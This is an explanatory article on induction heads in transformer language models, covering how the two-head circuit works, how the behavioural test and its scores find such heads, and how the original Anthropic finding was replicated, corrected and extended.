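# Induction heads: how one interpretability finding was replicated, corrected and extended

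## What induction heads are, and what it means for a finding to compound

Induction heads are components of transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They continue sequences that have already appeared in a text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", and a few sentences later "Mrs" appears again and the model has to predict the next word. An induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dursley". In general, after the sequence [A][B] … [A], an induction head predicts [B].

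The rule works for any A and B. A model can learn during training that "Obama" often follows "Barack" and store that fact in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. An induction head relies only on the text in front of it, so it also works on random strings and on names that did not appear in the model's training data. The rule helps when text repeats, but it produces a characteristic mistake when a repeated word is followed by something new. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* through the stretch of training in which these heads form. The model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a name that the paragraph repeats. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier cases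 of "Mrs".

The finding comes from the AI company Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, first described induction heads on 22 December 2021, in models far smaller than any in commercial use, and named them by analogy with inductive reasoning. The paper by Olsson and colleagues, published on 8 March 2022, covered 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters (weights). It proposed that induction heads might account for most of a language model's ability to learn from the text it is reading. Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

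Interpretability researchers still use induction heads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use them as a case study in three chapters of their long survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They also argue that the field needs standardised evaluation before it can become "a cumulative scientific discipline". Research on induction heads has accumulated in a field where, by its own practitioners' account, this is not yet normal.

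### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary in the 2021 paper held about 50,000 of them. Spacing affects how text is split. "Ralph" with a space before it can be a single token, while "Ralph" straight after an opening quotation mark may split into "R" and "alph". The A and B of the induction rule are tokens, so completing one name can take several applications of the rule.

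At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss at that position, measured in nats, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats when *p* is one half, 2.30 when *p* is one in ten, and zero when *p* is one. Because the scale is logarithmic, differences in loss correspond to ratios of probability. A loss that is lower by 0.4 nats means the model gave the right token about one and a half times the probability, on a geometric average.

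Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers: 768 of them in the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, 5,120 in their largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. This running vector at each position is the residual stream, and leaving aside some rescaling its arithmetic is plain addition:

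stream after layer *n* = stream before layer *n* + attention output + MLP output

The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers added, and the model converts it into next-token probabilities. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can isolate what any one component added, which is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to analysis.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among that position and the earlier ones, then copies a mixture of the information there, weighted by the attention each received. Elhage and colleagues stressed that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies, with a different set of weights determining each. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. The 13-billion-parameter model had 40 layers of 40 heads, or 1,600 in all.

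The other half of a layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position independently. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) describes little success in understanding them and leaves them out. Its models were attention-only and had at most two layers, while GPT-3 had 96 layers with MLPs. Induction heads were therefore first discovered in toy models. The paper reports that large models form many of them too, but the evidence for that appears in its follow-up.

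An induction head is defined by its behavior when a model sees a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and raises that token's probability. The tokens are random so that the model can't use the statistics of English to predict the next one. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so induction heads never form in one-layer models.

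Researchers test whether a component matters by removing it and seeing what gets worse, a method called ablation. Olsson and colleagues set a head's contribution to the residual stream to zero and measured the loss again, which they compared to knocking out a gene in an animal. Other researchers substitute the head's average output instead of zero. The compute needed for ablation grows quickly with model size, since a bigger model has more heads to remove and each removal takes more compute to evaluate. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, all on their small models.

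### Two senses of in-context learning

"In-context learning" means that a model gets better at something because of what is in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers use the phrase for two different measurements.

The better-known sense is few-shot learning, which Brown and colleagues made famous with GPT-3 in 2020. The prompt contains a few worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, followed by an English word on its own. If the model supplies the French, it has picked up the task from the examples. Researchers measure this as accuracy on each task.

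The other sense, which goes back to work by Kaplan and colleagues in the same year, does not involve tasks. Tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its start because the model has more context to use, so average loss falls as the context grows. Olsson and colleagues adopted this sense and measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. (Their paper writes the subtraction in both orders; in the order given here, a higher number means more in-context learning.) They called the choice of positions somewhat arbitrary. The first 50 tokens are enough to identify the language and kind of document, and the 500th is close to the end of the 512-token passages they used. "Token-loss difference" is a clearer name than "in-context learning score" because it doesn't imply that the quantity measures performance on tasks.

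*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) prefers token-loss difference as its measure of in-context learning because the result doesn't depend on which tasks the experimenter picks. The paper concedes that the measure isolates no particular behaviour, but holds that on average it goes along with few-shot ability. However, a model that only recopied repeated names would score well on token-loss difference and might still be useless at translation. The paper also measured a difference of roughly 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, though nobody would expect those two to be equally good at learning a task from examples. So "induction heads drive in-context learning" can be a claim about token-loss difference or about few-shot ability, and evidence for one doesn't automatically count for the other. Much of the later dispute over the paper stems from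 this ambiguity.

### When a finding compounds

A finding compounds when other researchers replicate it, use it as a premise or a part of their own work, extend it, and correct it without discarding its core. These four tests have some precedent. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what a science of AI would require, takes a list of virtues from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Two of them are scope, meaning consequences beyond what a theory was built to explain, and fruitfulness, meaning that it opens new lines of research. Kuhn was writing about theories, and induction heads are much more modest than a theory, but we can judge a finding by the same virtues.

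Rerunning someone's code and getting the same numbers shows that they reported their experiment accurately. A replication is stronger if it finds the same thing in a model that somebody else trained, because that shows the result was not a quirk of one set of weights. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which proposes a checklist for judging interpretability research by executing it, scores replication and generalisation separately for much this reason. The stronger kind of replication is rare. Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit studies look at a single model, often at a single point in its training, and that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, we usually don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it too. The 2022 induction-heads paper included two replications by outsiders on other models, although both were invited.

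Later work uses a finding when it would collapse if the finding were false. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces components of a language model, including induction heads, back to the training examples that produced them. If induction heads had been an artefact of measurement, it would have had no such heads to trace. It also found that scoring heads by their attention pattern alone picked out the relevant training examples less well than a probe of the whole head.

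An extension adds something new to a finding, whereas a replication finds the same thing in a new place. One early extension came from von Oswald and colleagues, whose work Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, mentioned in a note he added to its paper in February 2023. The task they studied was very different from completing "Mrs Dursley". Von Oswald's group showed that a repeated mechanism resembling an induction head could fit a linear model to data in the prompt by imitating gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks.

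The last test is whether a correction leaves the core of a finding intact, and the same 2021 paper contains a small example. After publication, Elhage and colleagues discovered that a bug in a software library they had written had distorted one diagram, which showed how strongly the heads in the second layer read from those in the first. The corrected version showed more interaction between heads than they had reported, with two of the induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The link between induction heads and the previous-token head did not change. This was an easy case because they were correcting a detail of their own work. Correction across research groups can be slower. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism.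 A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare.

Any finding will survive correction if its "core" can be reduced to whatever has not been refuted, so the core has to be something definite. For induction heads, it is that transformers with two or more layers form heads which pass the test on repeated random tokens, and that these heads work by building on an earlier head. It does not include the claim that they account for most in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues drew this line themselves, so it was not chosen in 2026 to avoid objections already raised. They defined the heads by their copying behaviour alone, treated the larger role as a thesis to argue for, and rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as correlational.

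A finding can be widely cited without compounding. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, repeats the 2022 claim that induction heads are a primary mechanism of in-context learning. It also credits their discovery to the 2022 paper, although they had been discovered three months earlier. Summarising is a survey's job, but it adds no evidence for the claim. A finding can also become famous without compounding. Olah recorded in his note that induction heads had begun to feature in debates about whether neural networks "understand" anything, as an example of a network running an algorithm. People in those debates can use the example without running the test.

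### What one case can show about causes

It is easier to document that a finding compounded than to explain why. There are several plausible reasons in the case of induction heads: the definition doubles as a test that anyone can run, the heads appear in many models, some of those models are public, and the authors worked at a prominent company and were early to the subject. *From Papers to Progress* (2026), which is about software engineering, emphasizes whether others can extract a claim, trace its evidence and reuse what the authors built. It is at least a reasonable guess that the same factors matter in interpretability.

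Comparing induction heads with other findings can rule out explanations for why later work built on them. If a finding from an equally prominent group led to no further work, prominence was not enough. A supposed requirement can also be ruled out if induction heads lacked it and later work built on them anyway. Checking whether later researchers ran the test or only mentioned the paper links a feature of the finding to its effect more directly than comparing outcomes does.

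The comparison cannot separate causes that arrived together or measure how much each contributed. The runnable test and the company's reputation came in the same few months, and we can't observe what would have happened if an unknown group had published the same circuit. The choice of case is also biased, since anyone who picks induction heads for study does so because they did well, and any feature of a success will tend to look like a reason for it. The contrasting cases reduce that bias but don't remove it, because each differs from induction heads in several ways at once.

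The record is also incomplete. Lan and colleagues observe that much of the checking in this field happens in forum threads, chat servers and private correspondence, where failed replications and small corrections are easily lost. If a finding has no visible follow-up, several people may have tried to build on it and given up.

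## How the two-head circuit works

An induction head attends to a token because of the token before it. In the sequence A B C D A, the head at the final A attends to B because an A precedes it. The identity of that earlier A is initially available only at its own position, one before B, so transformers use two heads. A previous-token head copies each token's identity into the next position, and an induction head in a later layer matches the current token against those copies.

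### What a single head computes

An attention head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. From the residual stream at each position, Q produces a query, K a key and V a value. The head scores an earlier position by taking the dot product of the current position's query with the earlier position's key, so the score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving attention weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using these weights, and O writes the average into the stream at the current position.

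Elhage and colleagues regrouped these steps. Writing xᵢ for the stream at position *i*:

score that *i* gives to *j* = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

output at *i* = sum over *j* of (attention from *i* to *j*) × (OV) xⱼ

The QK matrix, QᵀK, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, the product of O and V, determines what it writes. In the 2021 models, the stream typically had 768 dimensions and each head worked with 64, so both matrices were 768 by 768 with a rank of at most 64. Each head could therefore read from and write to only a small subspace of the stream, which let it leave information where most other heads would not change it.

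The QK circuit and the OV circuit are the two matrices extended to the vocabulary through the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding, which turns vectors into predictions. In a one-layer model, each circuit is a table of about 50,000 by 50,000 tokens, or 2.5 billion entries. The QK table lists how strongly each token attends to every other token. The OV table lists how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of every possible next token.

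Elhage and colleagues gave an argument for treating the two separately. If an attention-only model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed, its logits are a linear function of the tokens, leaving aside normalisation. The separation also leads to errors. One head in a one-layer model might learn to predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must then also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because attending to "keep" has the same effect on the output whether the head attends from "in" or from "at".

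### The circuit on A B C D A

Suppose the vocabulary has only the tokens A, B, C and D. Each has a one-hot embedding, a list of four numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 elsewhere. At each position, the residual stream has two slots of four numbers each. The "current" slot starts with the embedding of the token at that position, and the "previous" slot starts as all zeros.

The previous-token head uses only position to attend from each token to the one before it. Its OV matrix copies the contents of the earlier token's current slot into the later token's previous slot. Position 1 has no predecessor, so its previous slot stays empty in this example. After this layer, position 2 holds B in its current slot and A in its previous slot.

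The induction head is in the next layer. Its query at position 5 reads the current slot, which holds A, and its keys read the previous slots. Suppose a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0.

| Position | Current slot | Previous slot | Score from the final A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | empty | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.932 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | D | C | 0 | 0.017 |
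| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.017 |

The number *e*⁴ is about 54.6 and *e*⁰ is 1, so position 2 receives 54.6 / (54.6 + 4), or about 0.93 of the attention.

Finally, the induction head's OV matrix copies the current slots of the positions the head attended to, weighted by attention, so the result is almost entirely B. Scaling this copy by 5 raises the logit of B by about 4.7 and no other logit by more than 0.2. If the four tokens started out equally likely, the model now gives B a probability of about 0.97.

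At position 2, the previous slot determined where the head attended, and the current slot determined what it copied. Olsson and colleagues also found that in real induction heads, the identity of the attended token hardly affects the attention pattern but determines the output. An attention map can therefore mislead, because it shows the final A attending to B when the reason is an earlier A that the induction head barely attends to.

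A score of 4 is enough here only because the sequence is so short. With 500 positions and one match, the same score would put 10% of the attention on the right token, and getting back to 93% would take a score of about 8.8. A head that works over long texts therefore needs to give a match a much higher score. It also needs somewhere to put its attention when there is no match, since softmax always distributes the full amount. In that case, the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attended to a special token at the start of the text, which had almost no effect.

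### K-composition

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, which means that the later head uses the earlier head's output to compute its keys. In Q-composition, the later head uses that output to compute its queries, and in V-composition, its values. K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves.

In matrices, with E for the embedding, the induction head's score is

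score that *i* gives to *j* = (token *i*)ᵀ · Eᵀ · QK(induction) · OV(previous) · E · (token *j*−1)

The circuit depends on the *j*−1 at the end of the expression. Position *j* gets its score from the token before it, because the previous-token head has already moved that token's identity forward by one position. The matrices in the middle multiply out to a single vocabulary-sized table, which gives a high score when the current token and the token before *j* are the same.

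*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs can implement the circuit. In its construction, the first layer outputs the pair [previous token, current token] at every position, matching the two slots described above. The first layer needs only positional information, and the second needs only the similarity between tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trains such a network on artificial sequences of items and labels, leaving out the MLPs as "neither necessary nor useful" for the task.

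### Why one layer cannot do it

In a standard one-layer transformer, a head's attention score for a position can depend on the token there, the token attending to it, and their positions. It can't depend on the neighbours of either token, because no earlier layer has moved information between positions.

The sequence A B C D A should continue with B, and C B A D A should continue with D. Both have B at position 2, D at position 4 and A at position 5, so a one-layer head at the final A must give B the same score in both, and likewise D. The ratio of attention between B and D is therefore also the same, and a head that correctly favours B in the first sequence wrongly favours it in the second. With a previous-token head in the layer below, B's previous slot holds A in the first sequence and C in the second, so the later head can favour B in the first and D in the second.

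This argument covers only a single head, so a layer with enough heads might still solve the task. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something jointly, to prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states the limit in terms of sequence length, saying that a single layer fails if its size grows more slowly than the sequence. One layer could therefore solve the task for sequences of a fixed length, but it would have to be extremely large. The limit also depends on the standard transformer design, and Olsson and colleagues avoided it by letting each key mix in the previous token's key.

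One-layer models learn a cruder method instead. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were copying heads, which raise the probability of an earlier token wherever it could plausibly come next. The heads have no information about which token came before it last time. One-layer models can still do something that resembles induction when a word is split into tokens differently the second time. If " Ralph" appeared earlier as a single token and the current token is the fragment "R", a head can attend to " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works in one layer because the token " Ralph" contains the whole answer.

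### Reading the circuit from the weights

Elhage and colleagues did not start with the circuit and go looking for it. They took a trained two-layer attention-only model and measured, for every pair of heads in different layers, how much the later one read from the earlier one. For K-composition the measure is

‖QK(later) · OV(earlier)‖ / (‖QK(later)‖ × ‖OV(earlier)‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the earlier head writes to directions that the later head ignores, the product is small. They subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shape would give. What stood out was K-composition between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token and a little to the current token and the one two back.

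The bug that the authors later corrected was in this measurement. Reversing the order of a matrix product leaves its nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so their software did this to save time. But it also reversed the order when computing the norm, which can change the result. The faulty calculation happened to measure how much the later head's query used the directions that the earlier head had written to. An induction head matches its query against that information, so the measure responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

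They also checked that they could ignore V-composition, in which one head moves information that another head has already moved. Holding all attention patterns fixed, they ran the model repeatedly and fed the saved outputs of each run into the next, which let them remove every path that used V-composition. Removing those paths changed the loss very little. Most of the attention heads' contribution came from second-layer heads acting directly on the output.

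A large composition score shows that two heads interact, but not what they compute together. If the proposed algorithm is right, the induction head's OV circuit should copy, meaning that each token raises its own logit, and the combined QK table should match, meaning that each token scores highly against itself. In both cases, a huge matrix should map tokens roughly to themselves, which Elhage and colleagues tested using eigenvalues.

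An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If an OV circuit has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, such as a group of plural words or one word with and without a capital letter. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a matrix whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is unlikely to have arisen by chance. The calculation takes little compute, because reordering the product preserves the nonzero eigenvalues and reduces a 50,000 by 50,000 problem to one of 64 by 64.

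The test measures copying on average, and individual tokens can be exceptions. A two-token example makes this concrete:

| | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | 3 | 4 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 and 2, both positive, but attending to token 1 lowers the logit of token 1. A matrix's eigenvalues always have the same sum as its diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treated the test as strong but not conclusive evidence. Other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, supported the same conclusion.

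"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" plots every head by how positive its OV and QK eigenvalues are, and all the induction heads land in the corner where both are strongly positive. The QK result is not circular, even though these heads were first noticed for their large K-composition, because that measure is a norm and doesn't depend on sign. The product of the two heads' matrices could have been just as large with negative eigenvalues, in which case the induction head would have avoided matching tokens. The OV result is even further from being circular, because the K-composition score doesn't use the induction heads' OV matrices.

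This is unusually direct evidence for a claim about a neural network, but the 2021 paper had reverse-engineered only one induction head. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had since reverse-engineered others. Induction heads also do more than the minimal circuit describes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, found that the circuit's paths explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on loss in another two-layer model. Adding more paths raised the figure to 73.5%.

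### A second route in GPT-2

K-composition moves a token's identity forward and leaves the query unchanged. A model can get the same result by moving information about a position instead. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of this in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

On A B C D A, an earlier head at the final A would attend to the previous A, at position 1, and copy its position rather than its token, so the stream at position 5 would contain "position 1". The induction head forms its query by shifting this forward by one, to "position 2". Each key encodes its own position, so the query matches position 2 and the head attends to B. The OV circuit then copies B as before. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), which compares the two routes, calls the earlier head a duplicate-token head. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output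 goes into the induction head's query.

A matrix can shift a position by one if the model encodes positions as angles, as many do. For example, if the angle increases by 30 degrees per token, position 1 is at 30 degrees and position 2 is at 60, and a matrix that rotates by 30 degrees takes any position to the next. Real models use many angles that increase at different rates, so that distant positions don't coincide.

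Anthropic's models could not have used this route. They added positional information only to the queries and keys of each head, not to the residual stream, so the earlier head had no position to copy. GPT-2 does add positions to the residual stream. Both routes produce the same attention pattern and the same prediction, and which is available depends on how the model handles positional information, a design choice unrelated to induction.

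*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports a third arrangement in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next token. A blank has no current token to match, so an early head copies the neighbouring token into every position, including the blank. The induction head then looks for positions whose neighbour matches the blank's neighbour, which uses Q- and K-composition together. Some heads match on the token to the left and others on the token to the right. The copying in the weights is less clean than the attention. Over the whole vocabulary, one representative head made the copied token its top prediction for only about one source token in five.

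Induction is therefore one behaviour with several implementations. All of them need an earlier head to move information first, so the one-layer argument applies to each. But a definition based on the 2021 wiring would have been too narrow, because anyone who searched GPT-2 for K-composition with a previous-token head could miss an induction head that worked by position.

### Larger models

Elhage and colleagues had reverse-engineered induction heads in a small model, but in 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic said they were unable to do the same in models with MLP layers. That included the heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that seemed to match words by meaning. They expected, but had not shown, that those heads used a more elaborate version of the same QK circuit.

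MLPs make the circuit harder to analyze because they are nonlinear. In an attention-only model, the route from an earlier head to a later head's keys is a chain of matrices, which multiply into a single matrix that is the same for every input. An MLP on the route prevents this, since its effect on one signal depends on what else is in the residual stream. The two heads still have a direct route, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but that route may be only part of how they interact.

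Later researchers have made some progress on finding composition directly from the weights. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) worked mainly on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with MLPs. They first tried the composition score from 2021 but found it too noisy to use, because pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then split each head's matrix into its 64 components, each reading from one direction and writing to one direction, and scored the components separately. This worked well for Q- and V-composition. One component of a head that suppresses repeated names scored five standard deviations above that head's average when paired with the later head it influences. Deleting such components weakened the suppression, which showed that the links found in the weights affected the model's behaviour.

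The same method failed on induction. Merullo and colleagues tried it on a previous-token head in GPT-2 Small and an induction head in the next layer, as their test case for K-composition, and no component stood out. A plausible reason is that a previous-token head has to convey which of some 50,000 tokens came before, and that signal may be spread over many components, whereas suppressing one of two names takes little more than a single number. If so, the result isn't evidence against the circuit, though it still doesn't confirm the circuit from the weights.

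Rotary position embeddings, which Elhage and colleagues described as popular in 2021, create another difficulty. Models that use them rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position before comparing them, so no single QK matrix describes the head. Merullo and colleagues could not calculate Q- or K-composition scores for such models. They suggested comparing the earlier head with Q and K individually, but did not try it.

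## The test that finds induction heads in any model

Anthropic's researchers could not identify induction heads from the weights of large models, so in 2022 Olsson and colleagues redefined them by their behaviour. They admitted that the 2021 paper had been vague, using the name for any head in a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. To meet the new definition, a head must do two things when tested on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

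This definition doesn't mention previous-token heads, K-composition or eigenvalues, so passing the test doesn't show that a head uses the two-head circuit. The drawback is that "induction head" now had two meanings. *some common confusion about induction heads*, a LessWrong forum post by someone who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, calls them "mechanistic" and "behavioral" induction heads. The post's author had met many people who wrongly believed that researchers had worked out the mechanism in larger language models, when they had only observed the behaviour. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, avoids the problem in his glossary by using "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for the behaviour.

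### Why the tokens are random

In ordinary text, a head can look like an induction head without being one. When "Barack" recurs, a head may attend to an earlier "Obama" only because it learned in training that the two go together, as the copying heads in one-layer models do. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, knowing which tokens usually go together doesn't help, so the model can predict the next token only from the repetition.

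Choosing random tokens takes some care, because vocabularies contain tokens that a model rarely or never saw in training. Olsson and colleagues left out the most common and least common tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, shuffled the tokens of real documents. *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for the open-source toolkit Penzai, uses 20 random digits shown twice, because tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary tended to confuse the model. Gemma's accuracy was around 5–10% on the first copy, roughly chance for ten digits, and rose to 80–100% after the first four digits of the second copy. But digits recur within the sequence, so a single digit often doesn't determine the next one. In the tutorial's example, 0 is followed by 1 twice and by 5 once. This may be why the model needed to see several digits of the second copy before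 it could predict the rest accurately.

### The prefix-matching score

For a sequence of *n* random tokens shown twice, the score is

prefix-matching score = (1/*n*) × sum over *i* from 1 to *n* of (attention from position *n*+*i* to position *i*+1)

The second copy of token *i* is at position *n*+*i*, and the token that followed the first copy is at position *i*+1. For the last token in the sequence, the next token is the first token of the second copy.

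Suppose a sequence of 50 tokens is repeated once, so the second copy occupies positions 51 to 100. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token 1/51 of its attention at position 51, 1/52 at position 52, and so on down to 1/100. Its score is the average of these fractions, about 0.014. A perfect induction head puts all its attention on the correct token and scores 1. A duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token, scores 0 because it always attends one position too early.

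In this example, the right token is always exactly 49 positions back, so a head that always attended 49 positions back would also score 1 without matching anything. Varying the length of the sequence would reveal such a head.

Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens repeated four times, with a special start token in front, and averaged over ten sequences. Without the start token, some heads that did prefix matching on real text got anomalously low scores. By the fourth copy, a head can attend to the tokens that followed three earlier occurrences of the current token. The paper describes the score as an average over all the relevant attention weights, but a literal average could never exceed 0.5, because heads have to divide their attention between the copies. The paper reports scores as high as 0.94, so Olsson and colleagues presumably summed each token's attention across the earlier copies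 before averaging.

Induction heads differ in which copies of a repeated sequence they attend to, so a head's score can depend on which copies the test counts. Saanum (2025) showed the model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* and repeated it seven times. Among the induction heads in one layer, one attended most to the most recent repetition, another to the first, and another about equally to all of them. A test that counted attention to only one copy would underrate some of these heads, and a test with a single repeat could not distinguish them.

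The published definition also contains a mistake. In September 2022, the authors reworded it to describe prefix matching as attending to tokens that "were followed by" the current token. Taken literally, that phrase refers to the token *before* the earlier copy of the current token. The paper's next sentence gives the intended meaning, that the head attends to the token induction would predict. Later researchers who wrote out the score used the correct token.

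### The copying score and the check against weights

Prefix matching depends on a head's QK circuit and copying on its OV circuit, so Olsson and colleagues scored them separately. For copying, they ran the model on 25 random tokens without repeating them and converted what the head added to the residual stream directly into changes in the logits. They subtracted the average change and set negative values to zero, so only the tokens the head promoted counted. The score compares how much the head raised the logit of the token it attended to with how much it raised the logits of all the tokens in the sample. It runs from −1, when the head raises only other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the attended token. Many heads that copy are not induction heads, so a head with a high copying score must also have a high prefix-matching score to count as one.

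The conversion to logits skips the later layers, so the copying score misses any copying that depends on them. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues still counted it as an induction head, and guessed that later layers processed its output further.

To check that the scores measured copying and prefix matching, the researchers compared them with the weights of small attention-only models. For copying, they divided the sum of each head's OV eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. For prefix matching, they took the matrices through which earlier heads influence the later head's keys, weighted each by how strongly its earlier head attended to the previous token, and added them together. They then took the trace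 of the result, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. A large positive trace means that the head favours positions where the preceding token matches the current one. Both behavioural scores correlated well with their counterparts in the weights.

This is good evidence that the test works in small models, but the check isn't available in the larger models the test was meant for. The trace also covers only K-composition with previous-token heads. A GPT-2 head that relies on position could pass the behavioural test and have a low trace, and the test would still have classified its behaviour correctly.

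### From recipe to software

A forward pass, a single run of the model on a text, produces the attention patterns of every head. The researcher doesn't have to label examples, obtain the training data or train anything. But the researcher does need access to the attention patterns, so outsiders can only test models whose weights are public.

*Induction Mosaic*, a page on Nanda's website, applies the attention test to about 40 open-source models and displays each model as a grid with a coloured cell for every head. The test is simple enough that the page explains it in one sentence. It runs each model on repeated random tokens and measures each head's average attention to the token after the previous copy of the current one. Like much of the later work, the page leaves out the copying score.

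Nanda also co-wrote TransformerLens, an open-source library for looking inside language models. Its *transformer_lens.head_detector module* has a function that takes a model, a text and the name "induction_head". The function builds a grid with a 1 wherever an induction head should attend and a 0 elsewhere, multiplies it by each head's attention pattern and adds up the result. By default, it then divides this sum by the head's total attention over the text.

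The default score therefore differs from the one in the formula above. It includes a head's attention during the first copy in the total, even though there is nothing to match yet. On 50 tokens shown twice, a perfect induction head scores about 0.5 instead of 1, and a head with uniform attention scores about 0.007 instead of 0.014. If the perfect head attends to the start token during the first copy, an option to ignore attention to that token can bring its score back towards 1. Depending on the software settings, a score of 0.4 could be mediocre or close to the maximum.

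### Where to draw the line

Real heads' scores fall on a continuum, so anyone who wants to count or remove induction heads has to choose a cut-off. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this continuum, though they saw a clear subset of heads that scored far above chance.

One option is a fixed cutoff score, such as the 0.3 that a COAI Research tutorial uses on 50 random tokens shown twice. If the score is averaged over the second copy, a head passes when, on average, 30% of its attention from tokens in that copy goes to the right tokens. With TransformerLens's default scoring, it would need about 60%.

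The other option is to take the highest-ranked heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, averaged each head's score over 1,000 random sequences and called the top 2% in each model induction heads. They wanted to separate the heads that meaningfully perform induction from the long tail that don't. They chose 2% following earlier work on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task in a prompt. The cutoff selects one of the 48 heads in their smallest model and about 20 of the 1,024 in their 7-billion-parameter model. Ranking makes it easy to compare models of different sizes, but it labels some heads as induction heads even in a model that has none.

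The cut-off can also affect the conclusions. Yin and Steinhardt found no overlap between the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads in seven of their twelve models. But in most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. If they had counted the top 10% as induction heads, many heads would have belonged to both groups. They recognised this and described the two kinds of head as distinct but correlated.

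### What a high score leaves open

A head can attend to a token but take almost nothing from it, because the head's output also depends on the token's value vector. Feucht and colleagues partly corrected for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the start token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.4 on the correct token, whose value vector has length 1. The correct token's share rises from 0.40 to 0.87. This better estimates what the head moves, but doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses it.

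Heads with similar scores can also do different things, which the test can't detect. *some common confusion about induction heads* gives an example from a circuit in GPT-2 Small that predicts which of two names should come next. Four of the circuit's heads are in the top 10% of the model's heads on both prefix matching and copying. Two of them copy the right name into the prediction. The other two influence the prediction indirectly, by sending their output to heads that steer the name-copying heads away from the wrong name.

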